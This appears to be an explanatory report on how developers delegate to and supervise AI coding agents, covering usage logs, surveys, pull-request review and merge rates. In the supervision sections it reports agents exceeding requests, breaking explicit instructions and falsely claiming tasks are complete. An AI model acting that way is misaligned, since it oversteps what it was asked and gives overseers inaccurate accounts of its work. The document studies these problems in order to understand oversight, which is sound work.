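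Fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent of sessions, while deploying, configuring and otherwise operating software grew from 14 to 21 percent. A diff may not show a deployment, so if this trend continues, pull-request review will cover a smaller share of the work developers hand over.

Anthropic left non-interactive use out of this study, including scripts that start Claude Code with nobody in the conversation. It says such use makes up a substantial share of activity, so the figures probably understate how much people delegate.

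### Requests that would take a person a day

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, estimated how long an experienced person would need to do what Codex users asked for. In December 2025, 2.1 percent of individual users sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6 percent did. Over the same period, the share who sent at least one request of an hour or more rose from 35.4 to 70.2 percent.

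The hours are estimates of how long a person would need to do the work without AI. OpenAI had gpt-5-mini, one of its smaller models, read each conversation and estimate the hands-on minutes, with instructions to ignore waiting, approvals and the agent's own running time. An "eight-hour" request may therefore take Codex 20 minutes, and the figure doesn't show whether Codex completed the task.

To check the estimates, Johnston and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores. The estimates are good enough to separate easy problems from hard ones. But contest problems are short and self-contained, so the check provides little evidence about whether the model can recognize a full day's work in a large project.

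The model also tended to estimate longer times than the fastest solvers needed, which is partly expected because they were competitive programmers. If it overestimates ordinary work as well, some of the eight-hour requests would have taken less time. The increase over time is more reliable than the level at any one time, since a constant tendency to overestimate wouldn't by itself produce a twelvefold rise.

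The quarter is a share of users, not of requests, so a user who sends 300 requests in a month counts if just one is big enough. If one request in 1,000 reached eight hours, at random, about 10 percent of people who sent 100 requests would have at least one, compared with 26 percent of people who sent 300. Some of the growth may therefore come from people using Codex more, without their typical request getting any larger.

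The sample was also limited to 0.1 percent of individual accounts, all owned by people who let OpenAI train on their data, so it doesn't measure requests from companies or OpenAI's staff. Within a conversation, users were more than twice as likely in their first message as in their fourth to request work that would take a person over an hour. They tend to hand over the biggest piece first and then ask for smaller changes.

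METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours, with a 50 percent success rate. Anthropic compares this with the 42-minute turns at the 99.9th percentile and suggests that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. That may be true, but Anthropic also warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable. METR's estimate is based on how long the tasks take people, and Claude might finish a five-hour human task in well under 42 minutes.

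### Several agents at once

OpenAI's clearest comparison between its staff and other users is the number of agents each person runs at the same time. Individual users have personal plans, and organizational users have Business or Enterprise plans. The staff figures include lawyers and recruiters as well as engineers. All figures are for periods ending around 11 June 2026.

| | Individual users | Organizational users | OpenAI staff |
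|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days, among people active on ChatGPT or Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of the text that both products generated | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

The second row measures text in tokens, the small units that models read and write, and shows how much a few heavy users can affect a total. Fewer than one in 100 active individual users used Codex, but it accounted for about a sixth of the text generated by all individual users.

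Johnston and colleagues counted agents as running at once if their turns in separate conversations overlapped for more than 30 seconds. They recorded each person's peak for the week, so one brief overlap was enough to set that week's figure. Nearly 29 percent of OpenAI staff ran five or more agents at once. Most of the outside users who ran agents in parallel never ran more than two at once.

Total running time differs even more between typical and heavy users. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, they ran for about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock and more than one person could watch one agent at a time. Running time at the 99th percentile also grew outside OpenAI, by about 25 percent for organizational users and 50 percent for individuals, but the median outside user still ran Codex only occasionally.

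Cursor's logs show a similar divide among its customers. Hollick's *The asymmetry of token consumption* reports that the top 10 percent of users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks. Among the most engaged users, 86.6 percent started a new agent chat while another agent was running, and 40.4 percent did so while at least two were. Among users between the 50th and 90th percentiles, the figures were 25.2 and 3.1 percent, respectively.

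Even that second group is more active than half of Cursor's users, so the share among all users is probably lower than the group's 25.2 percent. The measure also counts anyone who did this just once in 28 days.

Cursor grouped users by how many tokens they consumed and found that 81 percent of power users used subagents on 29 June 2026, compared with 15 percent of users in the median band. A subagent is a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job. Running more agents consumes more tokens, so grouping users this way guaranteed some difference.

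Heavy users can also distort an average. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, reports from Cursor's data that the top 1 percent of users generate 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code a week, about as much as 45 median developers. If, for example, 99 people each wrote 800 lines a week and one wrote 36,000, the average would be 1,152 lines, 44 percent more than the typical person wrote. Line counts don't show whether the top users also produce 45 times as many bugs, a question the newsletter raises.

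### From a cloud conversation to a merged pull request

People often send a cloud agent more than one message. In Cursor's June 2026 figures on conversations between people and its cloud agents, about a third of those with a single turn opened a pull request, compared with more than four in five of those with 12 or more turns. Of those pull requests, 67 percent merged when the conversation had a single turn and 59 percent when it had 12 or more. The last two rows below are calculated from Cursor's figures.

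| | One turn | 12 or more turns |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that opened a pull request | About 33% | Over 80% |
| Those pull requests that merged | 67% | 59% |
| Merged pull requests per 100 conversations | About 22 | About 47 or more |
| Turns per merged pull request | About 4.5 | Roughly 25 |

Longer conversations lead to a merged change about twice as often, but they take more than five times as many turns per merged pull request. Cursor presents these results as a case for staying in the conversation, under the heading "A few more turns go a long way". It doesn't show whether the changes from longer conversations were larger or better.

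The figures do not show that sending more messages causes more pull requests. Someone who asks a cloud agent how a piece of code works may not want a pull request and may stop after one answer, and people whose first attempt goes badly may give up early. Those who have spent 12 turns on a feature are more likely to want a pull request. The lower merge rate for long conversations could also reflect harder tasks.

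These conversations show that developers sometimes supervise agents that work without permission prompts. A person who sends a cloud agent a dozen messages is shaping the result before review starts. The merge rate, however, doesn't reflect how closely anyone reviewed a change, because one merged unread counts the same as one that three people examined.

In Cursor's productivity index, the median pull request more than doubled in size from the first week of January, while AI edits per developer nearly tripled. Cursor calls this evidence that developers are shipping more. A reviewer who handles the same number of pull requests may also have about twice as much to read.

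### The makers' own staff

Some of the most striking figures come from employees of the companies that make the agents. In February 2026, Nelle and Robbins wrote in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers* that cloud agents created more than 30 percent of the pull requests merged at Cursor. Other accounts from that time put the share at 35 percent.

Daily News' July digest, *Cursor AI Reports 56% of Merged Pull Requests Now Generated by Cloud*, gives a later figure of 56 percent, up from 10 percent in December. It attributes the figure to Cursor but doesn't link to a statement from the company. The figure is unconfirmed but plausible, since it falls between the February share and the more than 60 percent reached by September.

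All these percentages are shares of pull requests, regardless of the size of the change. Nelle and Robbins's examples include a small change to a text label and a feature that links plugins to their source code, and each could count as one pull request. A share of 60 percent therefore doesn't mean that cloud agents wrote 60 percent of Cursor's code. The figure also doesn't cover pull requests by Cursor's customers.

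Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among its customers, experienced users interrupted Claude more often than new ones. Both findings can be true because the staff figure tracks a group over time and counts interventions per session, while the customer figure compares people with different amounts of experience and counts interruptions per turn.

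These figures come from different groups, so combining them can give a false picture of the typical developer. Some individual Codex users gave an agent at least one day-long task in a month, fewer than a third of OpenAI's staff ran five agents at once, and Cursor's own engineers merged mostly cloud-written code.

Johnston and colleagues treat OpenAI as a preview of what others may do later. This view has some support, since OpenAI's staff divided their work between Codex and ChatGPT in the second half of 2025 much as organizational customers did by June 2026. But OpenAI's employees have no usage limits, know the models unusually well and received training during a company-wide push to adopt Codex. A customer who pays for every extra hour of agent time may never use 71 hours of it in a day, however good the agents become.

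## What developers say about supervising agents

Usage logs don't show how closely people watch their agents or how tiring the supervision is, so researchers have to ask developers. The most detailed answers come from a study by Wu and colleagues, published in November 2026, that surveyed 203 developers. 83 percent said agents had reduced their workload, but most also found much of the supervision very demanding.

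### Who answered

Wu and colleagues recruited people over five weeks in August and September 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn. They paid up to $6 for a valid response and rejected almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions.

They removed 122 responses for problems such as missing answers, failed attention checks and duplicates. Five of these came from respondents who said they were bots or language models. They then dropped 251 responses that took less than 13 minutes. All of these came from the social media group, whose completion times fell into a fast cluster and a slow one. After a manual review, they removed seven more, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

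The time limit probably excluded some real developers who answer quickly. But it excluded no one from Prolific, and the main results pointed in the same direction in both groups, so the limit is unlikely to have produced them.

Half of the final 203 respondents used agents daily, and about 64 percent of those who named a country lived in the United States. All were volunteers who currently use agents, so the sample leaves out people who tried agents and gave up, and the percentages aren't estimates for developers in general. Because each person answered only once, a link between two answers doesn't show which caused the other.

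### How much freedom they give an agent

Respondents rated how independently they let agents work on each of 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53 percent gave a 4 or 5, compared with 34 percent for planning. But answers varied widely for every activity. For example, 12 percent kept the agent under close supervision for testing, and 13 percent let it plan independently.

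Some developers give agents a lot of freedom in nearly every activity, and others give them little. Wu and colleagues found that such differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variance in the ratings. Differences between activities, such as testing getting higher ratings than planning on average, explained only 2.1 percent.

Knowing both would still leave 70.3 percent of the variation unexplained. One developer may trust an agent with tests but not documentation, while another does the opposite, and some of the variation is noise in how people answer.

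The result also doesn't mean that developers ignore the stakes, because each respondent gave a single rating for "testing", which could refer to a weekend project or a hospital's software. In interviews with Dhanorkar and colleagues, developers said they reviewed changes to large existing systems closely, but some let agents work almost unrestricted on prototypes.

A survey of 448 Microsoft developers seems at first to contradict Wu and colleagues. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers where they wanted AI to play a role over the next one to three years and what they didn't want it to handle. Three AI models classified each answer by the most autonomy the developer would accept. Compared with development work such as coding, the odds of accepting more autonomy were 58 percent lower for design and planning, and 67 percent higher for testing, review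 and security.

But differences between individuals mattered more here too. In Choudhuri and colleagues' statistical model, task type, people's feelings about the task and traits such as tolerance for risk together explained 7 percent of the variation. Adding the remaining differences between individuals raised this to 49 percent.

In 74 percent of the answers, developers wanted AI to do no more than produce work that takes effect only after they approve it. A pull request that requires human approval meets that condition for code. Auto mode doesn't meet it for actions, so a developer could insist on approving code but give up approving actions.

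Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, suggests similar caution. Sixty-three percent of respondents said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60 percent blocked agents from making unapproved system changes. Yet Anthropic's June records show that most active command-line users of Claude Code had let at least some shell commands run without an approval prompt.

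These are different groups of people, but one person could belong to both majorities. Someone who allowed every Python command months ago may still think the agent asks for approval first. Developers' recorded settings are better evidence of what the agent can do than a survey, though a survey can establish where developers want the limit to be.

### Watching, waiting and stepping in

Fifty-seven percent of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. The 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a year earlier rarely did. The researchers suspect this was because the developers split work into small tasks that an agent finished quickly. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, so one company's habits may also have shaped the result.

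The two groups may also differ less than it seems, because "watching" can mean many things. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers using their usual agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes, then asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervise. From these, the researchers identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, sending the agent corrections, fixing code by hand, and updating the standing instructions for later tasks.

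The participants treated waiting as separate from monitoring. While waiting, one planned and started another task, and a second did other work or watched YouTube. A third read the agent's output for a bit, did something else, and stopped the agent if something seemed seriously wrong. That developer could truthfully report in a survey that they watch and intervene, but a log would record only the interventions. Observation is the best way to find out how much people watch, although these 19 participants knew that researchers could see their screens and may have paid more attention than usual.

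Developers step in mostly because the agent is doing the wrong work. In one of the logged coding sessions in *SWE-chat* (2026), a user asked for a change to a README, the file that introduces a project, but the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues looked for such problems in 20,574 sessions that developers had made public. They used a model to find and classify 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. The table compares the reasons in Wu and colleagues' survey with the closest types in these logs. An episode can belong to more than one type.

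| Reason for intervening | Developers who gave it (Wu and colleagues) | Closest type in the logs | Episodes (Tang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% | Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% | No close match | |
| Changed more than requested | 51% | Went beyond the request | 10% |
| Was about to change files it shouldn't touch | 35% | No close match | |
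| Was about to run a risky command | 34% | No close match | |

The survey percentages are shares of people, while the log percentages are shares of episodes. If an agent misunderstood every developer ten times and overstepped once, both problems could get the same share in the survey, but misunderstandings would be ten times as common in the logs. The logs therefore give a better measure of how often each problem occurs, at least among people who publish their sessions. But they miss cases where developers silently undo a change or fix it by hand, which only a survey can include.

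The most common problem in the logs was agents breaking an explicit instruction, which happened in 38 percent of episodes. None of the reasons that Wu and colleagues report directly matches this problem, so the survey may understate it.

Permission prompts rarely reveal that an agent has misunderstood its task. Fifty-seven percent of respondents wanted the agent to pause when their instructions were ambiguous, and 65 percent wanted it to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

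People tended to want agents to pause in situations where agents had gone wrong before. Of those who had intervened because an agent misunderstood a task, 66 percent wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40 percent of those who had not. Wu and colleagues found no such link for risky commands.

One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that giving an agent new context partway through a task rarely got it back on track, so the developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start over.

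### Careful with code, less careful with actions

About half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these 105 people, 61 percent often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other respondents. The survey shows that reading code closely doesn't guarantee close attention to actions. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out that careful code reviewers are also noticeably more careful about actions.

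The 61 percent also depends on counting anyone who picked at least one type. Across all respondents, the share who picked each type ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools. If people's answers about the seven types were unrelated, at least 81 percent would have picked one or more. Only 64 percent did, so the habit is concentrated in people who approve several types this way.

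People who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards.

Of the respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless, since some may rely on watching the agent instead, or may recognize worrying practices because they engage in them.

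Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands, without close review.

The answers call for some caution, because approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance is reasonable. Wu and colleagues also didn't ask about allow rules, which determine which prompts a person sees. A survey can't establish whether a closer look would have caught a dangerous command, which takes an experiment such as Anthropic's test with the planted command.

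### Less work that is harder to do

Seventy-two percent of respondents also said agents had reduced the mental effort their tasks required. But when Wu and colleagues listed ten supervision activities, 63 percent rated at least five of them very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents both reported a lighter workload and rated at least five activities this demanding.

The answers are compatible because an agent can save three hours of typing and still leave one hour of difficult reading. The activities people most often found very demanding were understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written (59 percent), tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (58 percent), and not knowing whether the output was correct and complete (57 percent). Wu and colleagues report no matching ratings for writing code by hand, so the survey doesn't show that an hour of supervision is harder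 than an hour of programming.

Developers also have more to check because agents sometimes report their own work inaccurately. In the survey, 41 percent of respondents said they often saw an agent claim to be finished when parts were missing or broken. Tang and colleagues found inaccurate reports of this kind in 23 percent of their logged episodes, and the share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, although problems became rarer overall.

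Sixty-nine percent of Wu and colleagues' respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents' code, and half admitted that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it most demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were more likely to admit this. Overload may lead to weaker review, but it could also be that people who understand less of the code find monitoring harder.

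Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues how they reduced the work of supervising agents. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the code followed it. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the changes for anything odd. When a technology was new to them, they often just trusted the agent. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month before. They had reviewed every line but had little basis for judging the code.

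Logs can measure how long a review took, but not how much the reviewer understood. A survey can reveal gaps in understanding, but only those that reviewers notice and are willing to admit.

### What developers give to other agents, and what they keep

Some developers delegate part of the supervision to other agents. Park and colleagues found many examples in 102 Reddit threads posted between May and August 2026. In one, an agent reviews another agent's code and sends back the problems until it finds no more. Some people use a reviewer from a different company because its model may miss different problems. One developer runs separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity, because a single general review tended to produce generic advice. Others use agents to detect when another agent is stuck, or scripts that run the relevant test after every edit.

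These arrangements are probably less common than they appear in the threads. Park and colleagues chose the threads with the most passages about supervision, which favors people with elaborate setups. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 12 percent said they relied on another AI tool to review agents' code. Someone also has to decide what the second agent should look for and when the exchange should stop.

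Developers keep some work for themselves because explaining it would take longer than doing it, and because they want to keep understanding their own systems. One Reddit user still wrote the difficult architectural parts, and another periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51 percent said they work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill.

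One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees read and approved every line because coworkers relied on them in meetings to know exactly how the code worked. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 46 percent worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

### What would make them grant more autonomy

Wu and colleagues also asked, as an open question, what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66 percent asked for more reliable work, such as code that fits the project and agents that test it themselves. The researchers sorted the other requests into three groups:

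| What the agent should be | Share of answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | 35% | A log of its actions that people can review |
| Bounded | 34% | Limits on what it can access, change or delete |
| Reversible | 19% | A way to undo every change cleanly |

Fifty-nine percent of the answers included a request for at least one of these three. One respondent would feel much more comfortable handing over work if it were hard for an agent to cause "a large, silent failure". Limits and a way to undo changes would help even with agents that still make mistakes.

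The wording of the question affected the answers. Among the 90 people who answered both questions, 32 percent requested limits when asked about autonomy, but only 12 percent did when asked what one thing they would fix or add. Requests for reliability were about equally common in answers to both.

Respondents said what they thought would persuade them, but people don't always wait for the conditions they name. A reviewable record was one of the things they asked for, yet only 20 percent said they log or audit what their agents do. If a product added such a record or a reliable undo, its usage logs could show whether developers then gave the agent more freedom.

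## What happens to agents' pull requests on public GitHub

For public repositories, GitHub records who opened each pull request, who commented and whether it merged. In these records, most pull requests from agents merge, often within minutes and without review by a second person. The rates vary widely depending on which pull requests researchers count.

### How researchers recognize an agent's pull request

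Researchers identify agents' pull requests by the traces each product leaves. For *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) searched popular Python projects for these traces. They identified Devin by its bot account, Claude Code by the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" in the pull request's text, and Codex, Copilot and Cursor by branch names starting with `codex/`, `copilot/` or `cursor/`.

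This method misses agents that leave no trace. Developers can turn off the co-author line, or have Codex write the code in a terminal and then open the pull request themselves. Squash merging, which combines a branch's commits into one, can also remove an agent's signature, according to Amplifying's *Methodology*. Amplifying finds a countable signal for 22 of the 34 agents it tracks, and the other 12 work under the developer's own identity.

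False alarms are rarer. Amplifying cites a study of 128,018 projects in which 0.25 to 2 percent of the traces were wrong, depending on the type. Counts of agents' work are therefore mostly too low. Comparisons with people are also less clear-cut, because researchers treat a pull request as human if they find no sign of an agent or bot, and so count some agents' work as human.

A change in the traces agents leave can also look like a change in use. Cursor signed almost none of its commits before February 2026, so its visible output jumped when it started signing them. The December edition of Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) reports 170 pull requests a week from Copilot's cloud agent and 9 from Google's agent Jules, down from more than 10,000 each in early November. These drops probably reflect a fault in the count, since two competing products are unlikely to lose almost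 all their users in the same month, although Amplifying describes Copilot's decline as real.

### The AIDev dataset and the volume since

Much of the research uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, collected from 116,211 repositories up to 1 August 2025 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). For most of these, it includes only basic information, such as the title, the dates and whether the pull request merged. A curated subset of 33,596 also includes reviews, comments and diffs. These come from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. Findings about review are therefore based on less than 4 percent of the dataset, from projects more popular than most.

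AIDev's mix of agents is now out of date. Codex opened 65 percent of its curated pull requests, and Claude Code opened 459, or 1.4 percent. In the week ending 8 November 2026, Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) counted about 1.7 million pull requests from Claude Code, about four-fifths of the total for six leading agents. Codex had 293,000, Cursor had 115,000, and Jules, Devin and Copilot's cloud agent had between 10,000 and 17,000 each. By late November, Claude Code was opening 1.9 million a week, about twice as many as AIDev contains in total.

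The figures for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are estimates, and Amplifying warns that large counts can differ by 30 to 40 percent from one measurement to the next. In a sample of the 3,652 most recent public pull requests in early November, 22.2 percent carried an agent's mark. In a smaller sample of public pull requests in late November, 17.8 percent did. Both percentages are minimums.

### How the merge rate depends on what is counted

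Different ways of counting give very different merge rates for Copilot:

| Copilot pull requests counted | Merge rate |
|---|---|
| All submitted in AIDev's curated subset | 43% |
| The same, averaged over ten types of task | 45% |
| Closed ones only | 55.0% |
| Closed ones that someone else had reviewed or commented on | 68.0% |
| Closed ones in popular Python projects, to November 2025 | 69% |
| Public pull requests in autumn 2026 | 68.1% |

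The first four rows come from AIDev. Copilot submitted 4,970 of the curated pull requests. By the cutoff, about 2,140 had merged, 1,750 had closed without merging and 1,080 were still open. The merge rate is 43 percent if the open ones count as failures. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) leaves them out and reports 55.0 percent. Some of the open ones may have merged later, so the final rate was probably between 43 and 65 percent.

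The 45 percent figure comes from Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*. They averaged the rates for ten types of task, so 15 changes to code style counted as much as 1,993 bug fixes.

The merge rate rises to 68.0 percent among pull requests that drew outside attention, probably because this group excludes many that people abandoned without comment. The increase is not evidence that a colleague's comment makes Copilot's code more likely to merge.

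The counting rules also change how the agents compare with each other:

| | AIDev, closed, to August 2025 | Popular Python projects, closed, to November 2025 | The same, adjusted for repository | All public, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 85.8% | 90% | 73.5% | 85.5% |
| Claude Code | 71.3% | 76% | 84.3% | 91.2% |
| Cursor | 74.6% | 54% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| Copilot | 55.0% | 69% | 59.6% | 68.1% |
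| Devin | 55.5% | 38% | 43.0% | 69.6% |
| People | 82.6% | About 85% | | |

The two middle columns come from the July 2026 study by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, which covers 9,428 agent pull requests in 489 repositories. They adjusted the merge rates for the fact that some projects merge a larger share of pull requests than others. Codex's merge rate drops from 90 to 73.5 percent after the adjustment, which suggests that much of its work went to projects that merge almost everything. Its lead over Copilot shrinks from 21 percentage points to 14 but remains statistically significant. The difference between Claude Code and Codex is not statistically significant.

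The two studies don't establish whether agents improved during 2025. Copilot's rate is higher in the later data and Devin's is lower, but the later data include only Python projects. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided each repository's period of agent use into four equal parts. The adjusted merge rate was 65.4 percent in the first part and 67.7 percent in the last. That difference could easily be due to chance, so there is no clear sign that projects accept more of an agent's work as they get used to it.

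A merged pull request can also involve a lot of human work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. Of these, 83.8 percent were merged, but only 54.9 percent of the merged ones went in without further changes. Less than half of the 567 were therefore accepted as first submitted.

### Why Codex and Copilot are not directly comparable

Copilot and Devin open pull requests through their own bot accounts. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them, as Russo (2026) explains in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*.

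Codex and Copilot also create pull requests at different times. A Codex user can inspect the finished changes before opening one, while Copilot, when assigned an issue, opens a draft at the start. Suppose each agent attempts ten tasks and succeeds at six. All ten of Copilot's attempts become pull requests and six merge, a rate of 60 percent. If the Codex user discards three of the four failures before opening any pull requests, six of seven merge, a rate of 86 percent. Codex's rate is higher only because three of its failures never became pull requests.

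The curated subset fits this explanation, since 22 percent of Copilot's pull requests were still open at the cutoff, compared with 4 percent of Codex's. The kind of work doesn't explain the gap in merge rates. If Copilot had received the same mix of features, fixes and documentation as Codex, its merge rate over all submitted pull requests would still have been about 43 percent, based on the rates Rahman and colleagues give for each type.

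The account that opens a pull request also determines whose attention counts as coming from outside. Suppose the online shop's developer comments on the invoice fix and merges it. The comment counts as outside attention if Copilot wrote the fix, because the bot is the author, but not if Codex wrote it, because the developer is then the author.

Microsoft's .NET team reports that 67.9 percent of its 878 Copilot pull requests succeeded, compared with 87.1 percent of those by Microsoft employees. The team warns that the two groups face different selection pressures. Employees can abandon a bad idea before anyone sees it, while Copilot's failed attempts are public from the start.

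### How few get a second person's attention

Russo reports that in AIDev's curated subset, 39.7 percent of agents' pull requests received a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and 24.2 percent received a formal review. These figures may overstate human attention because they include reviews and comments from bots.

Rahman and colleagues found that 90.6 percent of the agent pull requests they examined had no review comments, rising to 98.2 percent for Codex. They probably counted only comments on the code under review, while Russo also included general discussion. Neither count includes developers who read the diff without commenting.

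Many pull requests on GitHub merge too quickly for a careful review. In the curated subset, 57.7 percent of merged pull requests merged within six minutes of being opened. Merged pull requests that had a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. In projects that received work from both agents and people, 9.6 percent of agents' pull requests merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9 percent of people's.

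A fast merge gives the rest of the team almost no chance to object, though someone may still have read the code. A Codex user may spend half an hour on the diff before opening the pull request, then merge it immediately. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study of 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025 in which the reviewer was usually one developer working alone.

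For 2026, Amplifying samples merged pull requests and checks whether a person other than the author reviewed them. The main figures cover repositories that belong to an organization or have at least ten stars. The earlier samples come from Amplifying's *Autonomy and trust* (2026) and *Autonomy* (2026).

| Merged pull requests with a human reviewer | 7 May to 5 June | 16 July to 14 August | 30 July to 28 August |
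|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 78.3% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| Cursor | 87.5% | 70.7% | 77.8% |
| Devin | 41.7% | 32.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 44.4% | 30.5% |
| Codex | 38.7% | 32.0% | 28.6% |
| **All sampled agents** | **55.7% of 230** | **45.5% of 268** | **44% of 268** |

The per-agent figures are rough because the latest 268 pull requests cover at least seven agents, an average of fewer than 40 each. An agent's share could easily be off by 15 points. Claude Code's share fell from 44.4 to 30.5 percent between two samples whose dates overlap by half. The overall decline since the spring may partly reflect a change in which agents were sampled, because the later samples include ZCode, which has a low review rate and was missing from the first.

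The gap between Copilot and Codex is too large to be sampling error, but the account rule probably creates some of it. Codex uses the developer's account, so a developer who reviews its work isn't counted as a human reviewer, as they would be with Copilot. The rule can't explain the whole gap, because Cursor also uses the developer's account and a second person still reviewed most of its sampled work.

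In Amplifying's market report, 44 percent of merged agent work passes a human, although the report says that most does. The share across all agents' work is probably lower, because Amplifying draws samples of similar size for each agent, which gives Copilot far more influence on the average than its small output justifies. Weighting by volume would bring the figure much closer to Claude Code's 30.5 percent.

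The share of merged pull requests with a human reviewer is also higher when small personal projects are left out. For Codex, it is 28.6 percent without them and 19.2 percent across all repositories, according to Amplifying's *OpenAI Codex* (2026). For Cursor, it is 77.8 percent without them and 35.8 percent across all repositories, according to Amplifying's *Cursor* (2026). In a count of all merged Codex pull requests over eight weeks, only 3.5 percent had any record of review, by a person or a bot. Many of the rest may come from one-person projects, where there is no colleague to ask.

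### Why pull requests get rejected

To find out why agents' pull requests fail, Nakashima and colleagues read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests from AIDev, 109 from each of the five agents and 109 from people. In 67.9 percent of cases, nobody explained the rejection. Some of these never had a reviewer, because the contributor opened and closed the pull request on the same day without any discussion.

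| Reason for rejection | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.0% | 62.4% |
| Someone chose another solution | 9.2% | 15.6% |
| Inactivity | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Only an experiment | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| Too large to review | 1.5% | 0% |
| Bugs or broken compatibility | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Poor design | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Few of the stated reasons for rejection are about faulty code, so a rejection rate measures much more than how often agents make coding mistakes. A competing solution may make a good change unnecessary, and some pull requests are experiments that were never meant to be merged. Most of the pull requests rejected for inactivity came from Devin, which can close its own pull requests after a week without activity.

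Reviewers cited poor design in only 0.9 percent of rejections of agents' pull requests, but it may also have been the reason for many of the unexplained rejections. When a reviewer closes a pull request without saying, for example, that the codebase already has a rounding function, the developer who launched the agent doesn't learn what to tell it next time.

Nakashima and colleagues emphasize that seven reasons for rejection appeared only for agents, including excessive size and distrust of AI-written code. The sample is too small to show much of a difference between agents and people. Even if people's pull requests were rejected for size at the same 1.5 percent rate as agents', a sample of 109 rejections would contain no such case about one time in five. Distrust of AI-written code was the stated reason in only one case.

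### How much depends on the repository

The same pull request can merge in minutes in one project and wait for days in another. Russo illustrates this with two repositories, one that resolves three pull requests after 1, 2 and 4 hours and another that resolves three after 20, 40 and 80 hours. Most of the variation is between the repositories, so knowing a pull request's repository helps more in predicting its wait than knowing the average for all six pull requests.

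Russo found that differences between projects accounted for 39 percent of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to merge or close in 392 repositories, after adjusting for the agent, the size and type of the change, and the project's popularity, language, age and size. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 to 52 percent, and removing one unusual repository lowers it to 31 percent.

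Projects also differ from one another more in how they handle agents' pull requests than in how they handle people's. For waits of several hours, a project one standard deviation slower than average takes about 2.8 times as long as is typical for agents' pull requests and 2.2 times as long for people's. Rejection also varies more between projects for agents' pull requests. Unwritten review rules or automatic merging could explain this, but the public records don't contain enough information to test either.

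These differences make it hard to rank the agents. Of the 392 repositories, 285 received pull requests from only one of the five agents, so comparing Codex's average merge rate with Copilot's mostly means comparing different projects. A fairer test would give both agents similar tasks in the same projects and count the attempts that developers discarded before opening a pull request.

### How maintainers have responded

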